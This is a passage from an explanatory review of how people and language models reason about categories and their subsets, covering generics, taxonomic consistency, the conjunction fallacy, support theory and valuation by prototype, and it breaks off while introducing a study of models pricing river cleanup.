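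The original experiment used pictures, so the researchers chose ten models that can process images. They first checked whether each model could recognize the animals and objects and understood "all" and "some". Many failed the second check. When told that 20 blocks were on a table and 20 of them were red, several models tended to deny that all the blocks were red. Only two models, the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, passed both checks. A model that fails the block question could appear to fail a test of inclusion because it doesn't handle "all" correctly.

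In the main experiment, the researchers told the two models that "all bears", "some bears" or just "bears" (a generic) had an unfamiliar property, such as a made-up hormone, and asked whether one particular bear had it. They asked 12,000 questions in text alone and 60,000 with pictures, covering 100 categories, half of them living things, with 40 combinations of wording and property. Both models gave "Yes" the highest average probability after "all", followed by the generic and then "some", as people did. The effect of the wording was statistically significant in both models (p < 0.001), but with so many questions even a small difference would be significant, so the order is better established than the size of the gaps. The models also extended generics less readily for objects than for animals, which makes sense if writers mostly use generics about animals.

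The difference seems to depend on meaning and not just on whether a particular word appears. Padmanabhan and colleagues examined the larger model's activations for sentences with no question attached. In the middle layers, the activations for "every bear" were close to those for "all bears", "certain bears" to "some bears", and "a bear is daxable" to "bears are daxable". They didn't test whether changing these activations would change the model's answers.

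Generics also differ in how many exceptions they allow. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples that range from "squares have four sides", which has no exceptions, to "pit bulls attack children", which is true of only a few pit bulls. "Birds fly", which is true of most birds, and "ducks lay eggs", which is true only of some females, fall in between. All four have the same grammatical form, so a model has to use other knowledge to decide how much of the category each one covers. It has no such knowledge about an invented property such as "daxable", so it has to guess what kind of generic it is reading.

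Models can also treat generics too much like universal statements. In *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) generated about 370,000 examples and exceptions for some 17,000 generics and used them to test how models reason. They found signs that models confuse "birds can fly" with "all birds can fly", as people sometimes do. This is compatible with the Qwen3-VL results, because a model can extend a property more readily after "all birds" than after "birds" and still extend the generic too far.

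If a question just says "birds", it may therefore be more sensible not to extend the property to penguins. The arguments given to GPT-4 in the experiment by Han and colleagues said "all", so this ambiguity doesn't explain its choices.

### Replacing a dog with a mammal

Another way to avoid generics is to ask what is present in a scene. If there is a dog, there must also be a mammal and an animal. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, used this to test whether models carry facts up a hierarchy. They turned annotated pictures into written descriptions and asked yes-or-no questions about the descriptions, such as "Are there any dogs?" They then replaced "dogs" with the name of each wider category that contains dogs (canines, mammals, vertebrates and animals).

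Each version of a question came with four others about something outside the chain, so a model couldn't do well by always agreeing. It got credit for a version only if it answered all five questions correctly. The strictest score, hierarchical consistency, also required it to get credit for every level:

consistency = share of original questions for which the model gets the original and every replacement right

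The dog example has five levels with five questions each, and one mistake in the 25 answers loses all the credit. A model that got each answer right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would be fully consistent on only about 60% of such chains (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60). A low score can therefore come from a few scattered errors rather than a misunderstanding of the hierarchy.

Qin and colleagues compared seven text-only models with versions that developers had trained further on images. The image-trained version did better in six of the seven pairs, although the test contained no images. This advantage doesn't seem to come from knowing more about which categories contain which. When the researchers asked directly whether a cat is an animal, or whether it is a vehicle, the two models in most pairs did about equally well.

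The two versions also represented the hierarchy in much the same way. The researchers measured how closely the similarities between the models' internal representations of words matched the words' distances in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns into a hierarchy. The correlations were between 0.38 and 0.43 for every model, with or without image training. Within each pair, the two versions' word similarities correlated with each other at 0.95 or more.

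The image-trained models therefore seem to have made better use of knowledge that both versions had. This resembles the human results with uncomfortable handmade sofas, where people knew that one group contained the other but often didn't apply that knowledge. So asking a model whether a penguin is a bird is necessary but not sufficient, because a model may answer correctly and still not use that fact in another question.

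Similarity also mattered for Qwen2.5-VL, an image-trained model, which was more accurate about wider categories whose members look alike, such as equines, than about varied ones, such as vertebrates. This relationship was weaker and not statistically significant in the model's text-only counterpart. Appearance should logically make no difference, since a horse is just as much a vertebrate as it is an equine.

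Models also make mistakes when they have to infer a general rule. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), models had to propose hypotheses to explain observations about a tree of categories. Common errors included getting the direction of the hierarchy wrong and ignoring the hierarchy.

### Red airplanes and broken airplanes

Adding a description also creates a narrower category, since red airplanes and airplanes with broken engines are both airplanes. If airplanes are generally fast, red ones should be too, but broken ones may not be. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested whether models make this distinction for 199 pairs of a category and a feature. They measured how strongly a model expects the feature as the next word:

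gap = log p("fast" after "Airplanes are") − log p(most likely word after "Airplanes are")

The gap is zero if "fast" is the most likely word and becomes more negative as "fast" becomes less likely relative to the top word. The researchers expected the gap to be closest to zero for airplanes with strong engines, followed by airplanes in general, red airplanes, airplanes with broken engines and finally "slow airplanes". They tested ten sizes of Pythia and two of OLMo 3. Both are families of open models with public training text, and the versions tested had not been trained to answer questions.

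| Expected result | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
| "Fast" is more expected with strong engines than for airplanes in general | 82% in the smallest model, about 50% in the largest |
| "Fast" is at least about as expected for airplanes as for red airplanes | 71% in the smallest model, up to 96% in larger ones |
| "Fast" is more expected for red airplanes than with broken engines | 45% to 58% |
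| "Fast" is more expected with broken engines than for slow airplanes | 10% to 24% |

Guessing would give 50% in each row. The third result is the most revealing because a relevant description reduced the expectation of "fast" no more reliably than an irrelevant one. The fourth may be partly an effect of wording, since "slow" introduces the subject of speed and could make "fast" a more likely next word even where it would make the sentence false.

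The high scores in the second row show that larger models more consistently favour the plain statement, but not that they carry the feature down to red airplanes. A model that never predicted "fast" after "red airplanes" would pass just as easily. Jönsson and Hampton found a similar tendency in people, who judge a statement less likely to be true when it contains an extra modifier, even though they still tend to carry typical features over to the narrower category. The comparison is only approximate, because a writer may follow "Red airplanes are" with something unrelated to speed.

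Mun and colleagues also trained a small model on stories that included invented facts, such as "pezzdens are fast". When the stories only repeated the fact, the model passed the second comparison 90% of the time but the first only 3%. It seems to have learned a phrase more than a fact about a category. Training on a mixture of plain statements, individual examples, exceptions and explanations gave the best overall score, but this was only 51%.

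### Teaching a model an invented hierarchy

With real animals, it is hard to tell whether a model infers that sparrows share a property with robins or has read something that connects them. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by inventing both the things and their properties. Their hierarchy split in two at each of three levels, which gave eight things at the bottom. Each group had its own shared properties, so things in the same small group had more in common than things in different groups. The training text only stated which things had which properties and never mentioned the groups.

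The researchers mixed these sentences into the ordinary training text of partly trained models. The invented sentences made up about 2% to 4% of the text. One property, such as "chubbles bragely", appeared with only one thing, the "bisder". Its closest relative was the "ruper", so the test was whether the model would also expect a ruper to chubble bragely. For comparison, each of several control properties appeared with one thing from a different group. Sobotka and colleagues summarized the result as the induction advantage:

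advantage = average over sentence forms of [log p(relative's property) − average log p(control property)]

Both probabilities are for the ruper. If a model gave the property of the ruper's relative a probability of 0.02 and every control property 0.005, the advantage would be ln(0.02 / 0.005) ≈ 1.39. An advantage of zero would mean that belonging to the same group made no difference.

The models developed a positive advantage just by learning to predict text. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties, which were the only evidence of the groups. It also faded once the invented sentences stopped appearing in the training text.

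The models' activations also reflected the hierarchy. The researchers took the activations for each of the eight names from a middle or later layer and repeatedly grouped the most similar ones. This reproduced the invented tree exactly for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and came close for a 160-million-parameter Pythia. The same procedure didn't find the tree before the models had seen the invented sentences. The tree had only eight names and no exceptions, so it was much easier to recover than a real classification of animals would be.

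Models that had been trained on more ordinary text generally developed a larger advantage, but bigger models developed a smaller one when trained on the same invented sentences. The advantage was largest in the smallest model of each family, the 70-million-parameter Pythia and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can quickly memorize each fact separately, while a small one has to save space by grouping things. The Pythia results support this, since the larger models memorized the facts faster and generalized more slowly. The OLMo 2 results are weaker evidence because the researchers tested only two sizes.

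This doesn't necessarily mean large models reason worse about categories. The training text mentioned the bisder's special property thousands of times and never connected it with the ruper. A model that learned the text very well could reasonably treat the property as unique to the bisder. The result also applies only when the number of invented sentences stays fixed, whereas developers usually train larger models on more text.

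How a model groups things can also change with the prompt. In another experiment, the researchers trained two models on one grouping, then gave them examples in the prompt that implied a different one. With enough examples, both models extended a new property according to the grouping in the prompt. A list of animals at the start of a test could therefore affect which animals a model groups together, so a tester should use the same introduction when asking about birds, robins and penguins.

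## Probability judgments about a set and its subsets

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so nobody can be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. People who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy. Psychologists usually describe this mistake in terms of the word "and", but it is also an error about category inclusion, because the people who fit both descriptions are a subset of the people who fit each one. People here judge whether an individual belongs to a group, whereas in the robin and ostrich problem they judge whether a whole group has a property.

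### Linda the bank teller

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the standard example in 1983. Participants read about Linda, a bright, outspoken, single woman of 31 who studied philosophy, cared about social justice as a student and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then ranked statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement."

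Costello and Watts (2014) report in *Surprisingly Rational* that, at first, each group of participants saw only one of the two statements, and the group with the longer statement ranked it higher on average. That doesn't show that any one person would rank the longer statement above the shorter one. Tversky and Kahneman then tested this directly by giving both statements to the same people, and in some versions more than 80% ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable.

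They explained this by representativeness, meaning that people judge the probability that Linda belongs to a group by how much she resembles its members. She resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. This is close to the similarity explanation of why people extend a property from robins to birds more readily than to ostriches.

One objection is that people take "bank teller", when it appears beside "bank teller and feminist", to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. This would be sensible in conversation, where a guest offered "coffee" or "coffee with milk" assumes that the first is black. On that reading, neither group contains the other, and ranking the feminist bank teller higher may be correct. Researchers have tested for misreadings by adding "bank teller and not a feminist" as a third option, and by having people bet on outcomes so that the word "probability"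 never appears. The fallacy rate fell to between 10% and 50% in such experiments. Asking how many women like Linda fit each description usually gave rates of 20% to 40%. Misreadings probably account for much of the original 80%, but not all of it.

Representativeness doesn't explain everything either. According to Costello and Watts, people also commit the fallacy when judging imaginary aliens, for which they can't have a typical member in mind. They commit it about pairs of people too, as when the question is whether Bob is a bank teller and Linda is a feminist, even though the conjunction doesn't describe one person who could resemble a typical member of a category. People don't commit the fallacy with most conjunctions. It is most common when one part is unlikely and the other is likely, as with Linda.

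### Support theory and unpacking

Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a more general account in 1994, called support theory. In this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions, not to the sets of things that the descriptions cover. Each description has a level of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total:

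P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory also assumes that listing the parts of a category can raise its support but never lower it. If A consists of two separate parts, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) = s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose a bird has hit a window, and every bird in the area is a songbird, a seabird or a bird of prey. Each kind has a support of 2 when named. "Not a songbird" covers two kinds, but because it doesn't name them, its support is only 3. The judged probability of a songbird is then 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4, and that of "not a songbird" is 0.6. If the options are instead "a songbird" and "a seabird or a bird of prey", the second has a support of 4. Its judged probability is 4/6 ≈ 0.67, although it covers the same birds as "not a songbird". Psychologists call this unpacking.

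If someone judges each of the three kinds separately against its unnamed alternative, and the same numbers apply to all three, each kind gets a probability of 0.4 and the total is 1.2. With only two possibilities, the formula always gives a total of 1. People's answers show both patterns, and the excess over the correct total grows with the number of parts.

The theory is also consistent with the Linda result. It limits a category's support to the sum of its parts' support, but doesn't require the category to have at least as much support as each part. "Feminist bank teller" can therefore have more support than "bank teller". The theory also suggests that a language model may give different answers for "birds" and "robins, gulls, penguins and all other birds", even if it can identify them as the same set of animals.

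### Errors from noise alone

Costello and Watts argue that people follow probability theory but remember imperfectly. Suppose someone estimates a probability by counting remembered episodes that contain the event, and misreads each episode with a small probability *d*. If the true proportion is P, then

average estimate = P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d

The first term covers episodes that contain the event and that the person reads correctly, and the second covers false alarms. The result is always closer to one half than P is, because when an event is rare, there are more chances for false alarms than for misses.

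This explains why the probabilities of the parts can add up to more than 1. Two exhaustive possibilities total 1 on average, but three total 1 + *d* and four total 1 + 2*d*. Support theory builds the total of 1 for two possibilities into its formula, while here it follows from random misreading.

Noise also produces conjunction fallacies. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.05 for a bank teller and 0.045 for a feminist bank teller. With *d* at 0.1, the average estimates are 0.14 and 0.136. If the person draws on a hundred episodes, each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.03, so the smaller group will often get the higher estimate by chance. The fallacy should be most common when the two true probabilities are close together, and experiments have found this.

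The best evidence for the account comes from combining people's answers. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Noise distorts each of the four estimates, but the distortions should cancel because two are added and two subtracted. In two experiments, the average total was very close to zero, as predicted. This would be a surprising coincidence if people used unrelated rules of thumb to estimate the four probabilities.

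The simple version of the noise model can't produce a fallacy rate above 50%, because the narrower group's average estimate never exceeds the wider group's. Costello and Watts reply that controlled experiments mostly stay below that limit, and that the limit disappears if people misread complicated events more often than simple ones. Noise is a weaker explanation for the results on universal statements. On average, the students tested by Shafir and colleagues gave even odds that every athlete in a group was strong, but much lower odds that every unsuccessful athlete was. Noise pulls estimates towards one half, so it is hard to see how it could have pushed the second estimate so far below that.

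### Early tests on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 with equations of this kind. They asked for the probability that a random day in England in 2025 would be icy, snowy, both, either and so on, using 24 pairs of events about weather and politics. One of the equations divides a set into two parts:

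P(icy) + P(snowy but not icy) − P(icy or snowy) = 0

The models' answers broke such rules much as people's do. Totals were further from zero when an equation added more probabilities than it subtracted. Larger models had smaller errors, but none was fully consistent. Zhu and Griffiths didn't measure fallacy rates, so these totals don't show how often a model would rate a subset as more probable than the set that contains it.

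They preferred an explanation called the Bayesian sampler, in which the answerer combines a few samples with a prior expectation centred on one half. With N samples and a prior of strength β, the average answer is

average estimate = (N × P + β) / (N + 2β)

This is the noise formula with *d* equal to β / (N + 2β). Both explanations therefore predict the same pull towards one half, and we can't use the averages to tell them apart. Zhu and Griffiths chose between them mainly because of a theory that predicting the next word involves an implicit form of Bayesian inference.

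Models from the same period varied more on classic psychology questions. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models ten questions about beliefs, including a conjunction problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. On six questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles and sure sums, larger and newer models answered more like people and less consistently with standard decision theory. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six, and Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. A model that gets better at judgments may therefore not become more consistent in its preferences.

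### Jev and the altered problem

The Linda problem appears in many textbooks with its correct answer, so a model could get it right from memory. A study of Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, shows how misleading such a famous test item can be. Jev reads a description and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, without writing any text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev the original problem and an adapted one 500 times each, with the two options in either order. In both problems, one option was that a person had a certain occupation, and the other was that the person had that occupation and belonged to an activist group.

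Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times and the adapted version incorrectly all 500 times. On the adapted version, it gave the correct option an average probability of under 3%.

The researchers then wrote 30 more tasks that varied in subject, wording, grammar, language and how plausible the added detail was. Jev broke the rule in 54% of 15,000 answers, which is close to the rate expected from guessing. However, it was always wrong on nine tasks and always right on eleven. Guessing would have produced a mixture of right and wrong answers on the same task, so Jev's errors mostly depended on how each task was written. The order of the options also affected accuracy, which averaged 40% when the "and" option came first and 52% when it came second. On two tasks, reversing the options changed the accuracy from 0% to 100%.

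The 15,000 answers are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from only 30 different questions, each asked 500 times. Repeating a question shows how stable its answer is, but another set of 30 questions could have given a quite different percentage.

Memorization would easily explain Jev's perfect score on the original problem, but Imperatrice and colleagues say that their results don't establish that Jev had memorized it. The adapted version might have been harder for another reason, such as a more plausible added detail. Still, the contrast shows that a correct answer about Linda is poor evidence that a model applies the inclusion rule elsewhere.

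Stronger evidence of memorization comes from problems whose answers change. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 famous puzzles so that the answers became obvious. Models that solved the originals often failed the easy versions. They did better when the researchers kept the easy logic but changed the setting, such as from chameleons to football fans. The familiar wording had apparently led the models to reuse parts of the old solution. Some of the models reason before answering, including OpenAI's o1, which is shown "overthinking" an altered Linda problem. A tester should therefore use new descriptions and new groups, and include some questions for which the textbook answer would be wrong.

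### Whether the parts add up

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose language model that they ran with reasoning switched off. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, a second sentence could follow from a first, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked separately about the label, its negation, and the other two labels joined by "or". They read Qwen's answers from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word.

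| Check | Consistent result | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total for the three labels | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Average total for a label and its negation | 1 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| A subset is more probable than its superset by over 0.05 | Never | 8.4% of checks | 14.5% of checks |
| Probability of "Y or Z" minus probability of "not X" | 0 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

Jev's total for the three labels matches the human pattern, while Qwen's shows the opposite pattern. Support theory predicts an unpacking effect, in which naming the two remaining labels makes them seem more probable than "not X". Both models instead gave the named labels a lower probability. A model that shows one of these human tendencies may therefore lack another.

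Most of the pattern in Jev's answers looks like a shift towards one half. Since exactly one label applies, the single labels should average 0.33 and the pairs joined by "or" 0.67. Jev's averages were 0.38 and 0.62, which match the noise formula with *d* at 0.14. But random variation isn't the cause, because Jev's answers to a repeated question differed by only about 0.01. The negated questions didn't show the shift, and averaged 0.67 as they should.

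Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs when the researchers read its first-word probabilities. It did so in only 10 pairs when it wrote out its probabilities instead, and then it leaned slightly towards "yes". So part of the inconsistency came from the way the researchers obtained the answers. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) also supports distinguishing what a model represents from what it states, because its method recovered consistent probabilities from models' internal representations. But the method imposed the rules of probability, so the consistency alone doesn't show that the models were using those rules.

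*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) notes that the axioms of probability don't by themselves force answers from separate contexts to agree, so a model that gives inconsistent answers in separate conversations isn't necessarily contradicting itself. But the separation doesn't explain Jev's errors. Li and colleagues found that putting all ten questions about an item into one request made almost no difference, and in the Linda problem, both options are in the same question.

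The comparison also shows why we can't generalize from Jev to language models as a whole. The two models largely agreed on which labels were likely (rank correlation 0.87), but the sizes of their errors on the negation check were only weakly correlated (0.18). TypeSafe trained Jev to make fast decisions, and Jev can't write out its reasoning before it answers, for example by noting that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

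### Models that reason before answering

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) tested GPT-5, a general-purpose model that reasons before answering. They used an earlier study in which Americans estimated how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states and combinations of states, shortly before the 2020 presidential election. GPT-5 did the same task 553 times, each time given the age, gender, education and region of one of the participants.

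GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1. It still committed some conjunction fallacies, but only "single" ones, in which two events together get a higher probability than one of them but not the other. People also committed "double" fallacies, in which the two together get a higher probability than each event. For example, they gave a higher probability to Biden winning both Ohio and Michigan than they gave to him winning Ohio or to him winning Michigan.

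Imannezhad and colleagues connect this pattern with models of human judgment that use the mathematics of quantum theory. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5 sometimes averaged the two probabilities. If it gave Biden a 30% chance of winning one state and a 70% chance of winning another, averaging would give him a 50% chance of winning both. An average can exceed the lower probability but not the higher one. Psychologists have also proposed that averaging explains people's conjunction fallacies, though averaging alone would produce far more of them than people commit.

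The result suggests that a model that reasons can be much more consistent than models that answer immediately, but reasoning may not have caused the difference. GPT-5 is also larger and differs in other ways, and nobody ran it on Li and colleagues' items. The instruction to answer as a particular kind of person could have added errors. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and there seem to be few published fallacy rates for its successors, especially on problems that don't resemble the Linda problem.

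### Plausibility from penguins to animals

Porada, Suleman and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction*, also tested whether a model's judgments change smoothly as the category widens. They scored how plausible models found short events such as "a penguin flies", "a bird flies" and "an animal flies". Each step moves to a hypernym, a word for a wider category.

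Plausibility doesn't follow the subset rule. It is plausible that a person gives birth but not that a man does, and that a baby fits inside a shoebox but not that a person does. Porada and colleagues therefore used a looser expectation, that plausibility rises up to the most suitable level of generality and falls after it. For example, "a bird flies" should score higher than "a penguin flies" or "an animal flies". They measured departures from this pattern in two ways, both using the scores *a*, *b* and *c* of three neighbouring levels.

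The first measure, Concavity Delta, records how far the middle score falls below the average of its neighbours:

shortfall = (a + c) / 2 − b, or 0 if this is negative

Concavity Delta is the average shortfall over all such triples. If "a robin flies" scores 0.9, "a bird flies" 0.3 and "an animal flies" 0.7, the average of the robin and animal scores is 0.8, so the shortfall is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If "a bird flies" scored 0.85 instead, the shortfall would be 0.

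The second measure, the Local Extremum Rate, is the share of triples in which the middle score is higher than both neighbours or lower than both. It should be low because most chains have only one peak. But it also counts sensible peaks, such as the one at "bird" between "penguin" and "animal", and it treats a tiny dip the same as a large one.

The main model was RoBERTa, a small model that the researchers trained further to tell real events in Wikipedia from scrambled ones. On two sets of events, its Concavity Delta was 0.09 and 0.08, and its Local Extremum Rate was 0.52 and 0.51. Among three random scores in a row, the middle one would be the highest or lowest two thirds of the time, so RoBERTa's scores were only somewhat smoother than random ones. For example, the model rated it plausible that a person breathes but not that a dentist does.

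Giving the model each word's chain of wider categories barely changed these results. Porada and colleagues had more success with a rule that gave each event the highest score found anywhere further up its chain. This cut the Local Extremum Rate to zero and brought the scores closer to human judgments. Under this rule, however, plausibility can never rise from a category to a wider one, so "a penguin flies" must score at least as high as "a bird flies", and the scores can't show that penguins are an exception.

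A model could therefore do well on both measures and still be wrong about penguins. The results also provide little evidence about current models, since RoBERTa is tiny by today's standards. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) presents the same RoBERTa experiment. A repeat on newer models would need to check both how many peaks there are and whether each falls at a sensible level.

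## Pricing a group by its typical member

According to a theory called valuation by prototype, people price or rank a group by how they feel about its typical member, such as a robin for birds, and largely ignore how many members the group has. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, used the theory to explain some odd results from surveys that ask what people would pay for things nobody sells, such as the survival of a rare species.

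The theory is about preferences, whereas the experiments on robins and ostriches were about judgments. Nearly all the direct evidence for the theory comes from studies of people. One large experiment has tested how language models value goods that contain other goods. Other experiments offer less direct evidence by showing how much a model's prices depend on how someone asks for them.

### From one bird to all birds

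The argument has five steps:

1. A stated price mostly expresses how strongly someone feels about a thing.
2. Feelings respond to a mental picture of the thing, so two descriptions of the same thing can get different values.
3. The mental picture of a group is usually a picture of its prototype. People already have one for birds, and they quickly form one for a new group, such as the days of a seaside holiday.
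4. The feeling about the prototype therefore sets the price of the whole group.
5. The size of the group has little effect on the price unless something draws attention to it.

One study that supports the first step asked 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum about public issues, such as pollution that threatened peregrine falcons. Each visitor answered on only one of four scales: dollars, political support, importance, or the satisfaction they would expect from contributing. The researchers ranked 37 issues by their average answers on each scale, and the dollar ranking correlated with the other three at 0.76 to 0.84. People who name a price therefore seem to be doing much the same thing as people who rate how much an issue matters. The rankings average over many visitors, so one person's answers on different scales could agree less well.

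In the fourth step, typicality determines which bird comes to mind. The person's feelings about that bird determine the price, so someone who finds robins typical but dislikes them should put a low price on birds.

In his 2002 Nobel lecture, Kahneman restated the theory in terms of sums and averages. The value of saving a group of birds should behave like a sum, because each bird adds something, though perhaps less than the one before. But the features of a prototype behave like averages, which come to mind more easily than sums, so people use the average instead. Kahneman and Frederick's *Representativeness Revisited* (2002) likewise explains the Linda problem as people replacing a hard question with an easier one.

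Suppose someone values a songbird at $6 and a seabird at $4. If they price a group by its average member, they won't pay more for two of each than for one of each, because the average stays at $5 even though the total rises from $10 to $20. Psychologists call this extension neglect. The price can also fall as the group grows, because adding a seabird to a single songbird lowers the average from $6 to $5 even though it raises the total from $6 to $10. Such a drop would break monotonicity, the rule that a bundle of goods is worth at least as much as any part of it.

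A group's average value can differ from the value of its typical member. In a flock of nine sparrows and one kakapo, the typical bird is a sparrow, but the kakapo could raise the average value a lot. Most of the experiments use groups of similar things, for which the two values are nearly equal. They can show that people neglect a group's size, but not whether people judge the group by its average or by its typical member.

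### Birds, lakes and wilderness areas

In the best-known experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. Different groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died each year. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that all three groups imagined a similar scene, an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and chose an amount based on how they felt about it.

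This experiment varied the number of birds, not the category. Other studies compared a whole with a part of it. Toronto residents offered only slightly more to clean every polluted lake in Ontario than to clean those in one region of the province. Residents of four western American states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas there than to protect one.

The larger good still got the higher price, so these answers satisfy monotonicity. They look much worse by a stricter standard, the add-up test proposed by the economist Peter Diamond. Apart from small effects of having less money left, it requires that

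price of A and B = price of A + price of B to someone who already has A

If 57 wilderness areas are worth 28% more than one, the other 56 together add only 28% of the price of a single area. That could be reasonable for someone who wants some wilderness to exist and doesn't care how much. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because in several studies, reminding people of the alternatives or of what they already had barely changed their answers. They also point out that polluters would benefit if cleaning a few of Ontario's lakes satisfied the public's demand for clean lakes.

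The order of the questions can matter even more than the size of the good. People asked only about protection from oil spills off the coast of Alaska would pay $85 for it. Others first priced environmental programs in general and then divided that amount among narrower and narrower causes, which left only $0.29 for the same protection. Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch reported similar findings in 1992. Economists call this embedding, because the second method values a good as part of a larger one. People who saw the long list of causes may have thought of things they cared about more, in which case $85 was too high. But the two figures can't both be what the protection is worth to people. For birds, the equivalent would be to price robins directly and then as a share of the price of all birds.

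The theory applies best to groups whose members are alike. A list of eagles and fish has no obvious prototype, and there is some evidence that people value such lists by their most valuable item. They seem to estimate frequencies in a similar way. Estimates of how many Stanford students major in either English or geography were barely higher than estimates for the larger of the two subjects.

This makes some scope tests easy to pass for the wrong reason. In one survey, people said they would pay more to undo chemical damage to peregrine falcons, bald eagles and two obscure kinds of fish than to the fish alone. The researchers took this as evidence that people respond to scope. But people who priced each list by its most valued species would also have offered more for the longer list, because it included eagles. A better test would have compared the full list with the eagles alone.

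### Broken cups and saucers

Adding items to a set can also lower the price people put on it. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 104 students to imagine a clearance sale at a shop where dinnerware sets usually cost $30 to $60. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups and eight saucers. Nine of the added pieces were broken, so the larger set had seven more usable pieces.

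| What students saw | Price of 24 intact pieces | Price of 31 intact and 9 broken pieces |
|---|---|---|
| One set only | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Both sets | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Hsee called the pattern in the first row the less-is-better effect. The economist John List later found a similar effect with sets of baseball cards in a real market.

Hsee acknowledges that students who saw only one set didn't knowingly prefer the smaller one. The inconsistency is between groups of students, as it was in the earliest version of the Linda experiment. A language model that answers each question in a new conversation can't compare the two sets either.

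The result fits better with the idea that people judge a set by its average quality than with the idea that they picture a typical piece. Broken saucers lower the average, but most pieces in both sets are intact, so someone picturing a typical piece would probably picture an intact one both times. Hsee instead explains the result by how easy each feature is to judge. Without a comparison, it is hard to tell whether 24 or 31 intact pieces is a lot, but easy to tell that broken saucers are bad. Seeing the sets together makes the numbers easy to compare.

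A later replication of Hsee's studies with 403 people supports only half of this explanation. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk, reports the results as effect sizes, which measure a difference relative to how much people's answers vary. For students who saw one dinnerware set, the effect was 0.97 in the original study and 0.76 in the replication. For those who saw both, the preference for the larger set shrank from 0.37 to 0.09. The talk suggests that this smaller preference may count against the proposed mechanism. Showing people both options may also correct the error less reliably than Hsee's results implied.

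### Whether better surveys solve the problem

Economists who defend these surveys have blamed such results on poor technique, arguing that a well-designed survey produces higher prices for larger goods. One example is a survey about threatened fish, described in *Non-use Economic Values for Little-Known Aquatic Species at Risk*, in which households would pay more for a group of five species than for one of its members, a small fish called the pugnose shiner. For some improvement in the shiner's state, they would pay an average of $12.16 a year, compared with $12.76 per species, or about $64 in total, for the group. For a large improvement, they would pay $25.11 for the shiner alone and $16.00 per species, or $80 in total, for the group.

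In an unpublished study of drinking water, the amount people were willing to pay to reduce a risk rose from $3.78 to $15.23 when the risk rose 600-fold. People evidently noticed the difference, but a fourfold increase seems inadequate.

Kahneman and colleagues accept that people respond to size when the question draws attention to it and gives them something to compare it with. But they found that people then add size on as a separate feature. In one study, people decided how much of a $40 contribution to divert to a species whose numbers had fallen in a nature reserve. A steeper decline raised the contribution by nearly the same amount for popular and unpopular species. If people had valued the individual animals, a steeper decline should have mattered more for the species they liked better.

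Both sides therefore have supporting evidence, because a survey can easily pass a scope test and fail the add-up test. A scope test requires only that the larger good be worth at least as much as the smaller one, while the add-up test also limits how much more or less it can be worth. Given the results with fish, the claim by Kahneman and colleagues that inadequate sensitivity to scope is "inevitable" in surveys about quantity seems too strong to apply to every kind of survey. The fish survey may have done better partly because its group contained several distinct species.

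### Six models vote on cleaner rivers

Alexander and Kling used the same kind of test on language models. Their survey came from Christian Vossler and colleagues, who had given it to households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. It grades water condition from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded). The nine policies paired each of three improvements with each of three areas.

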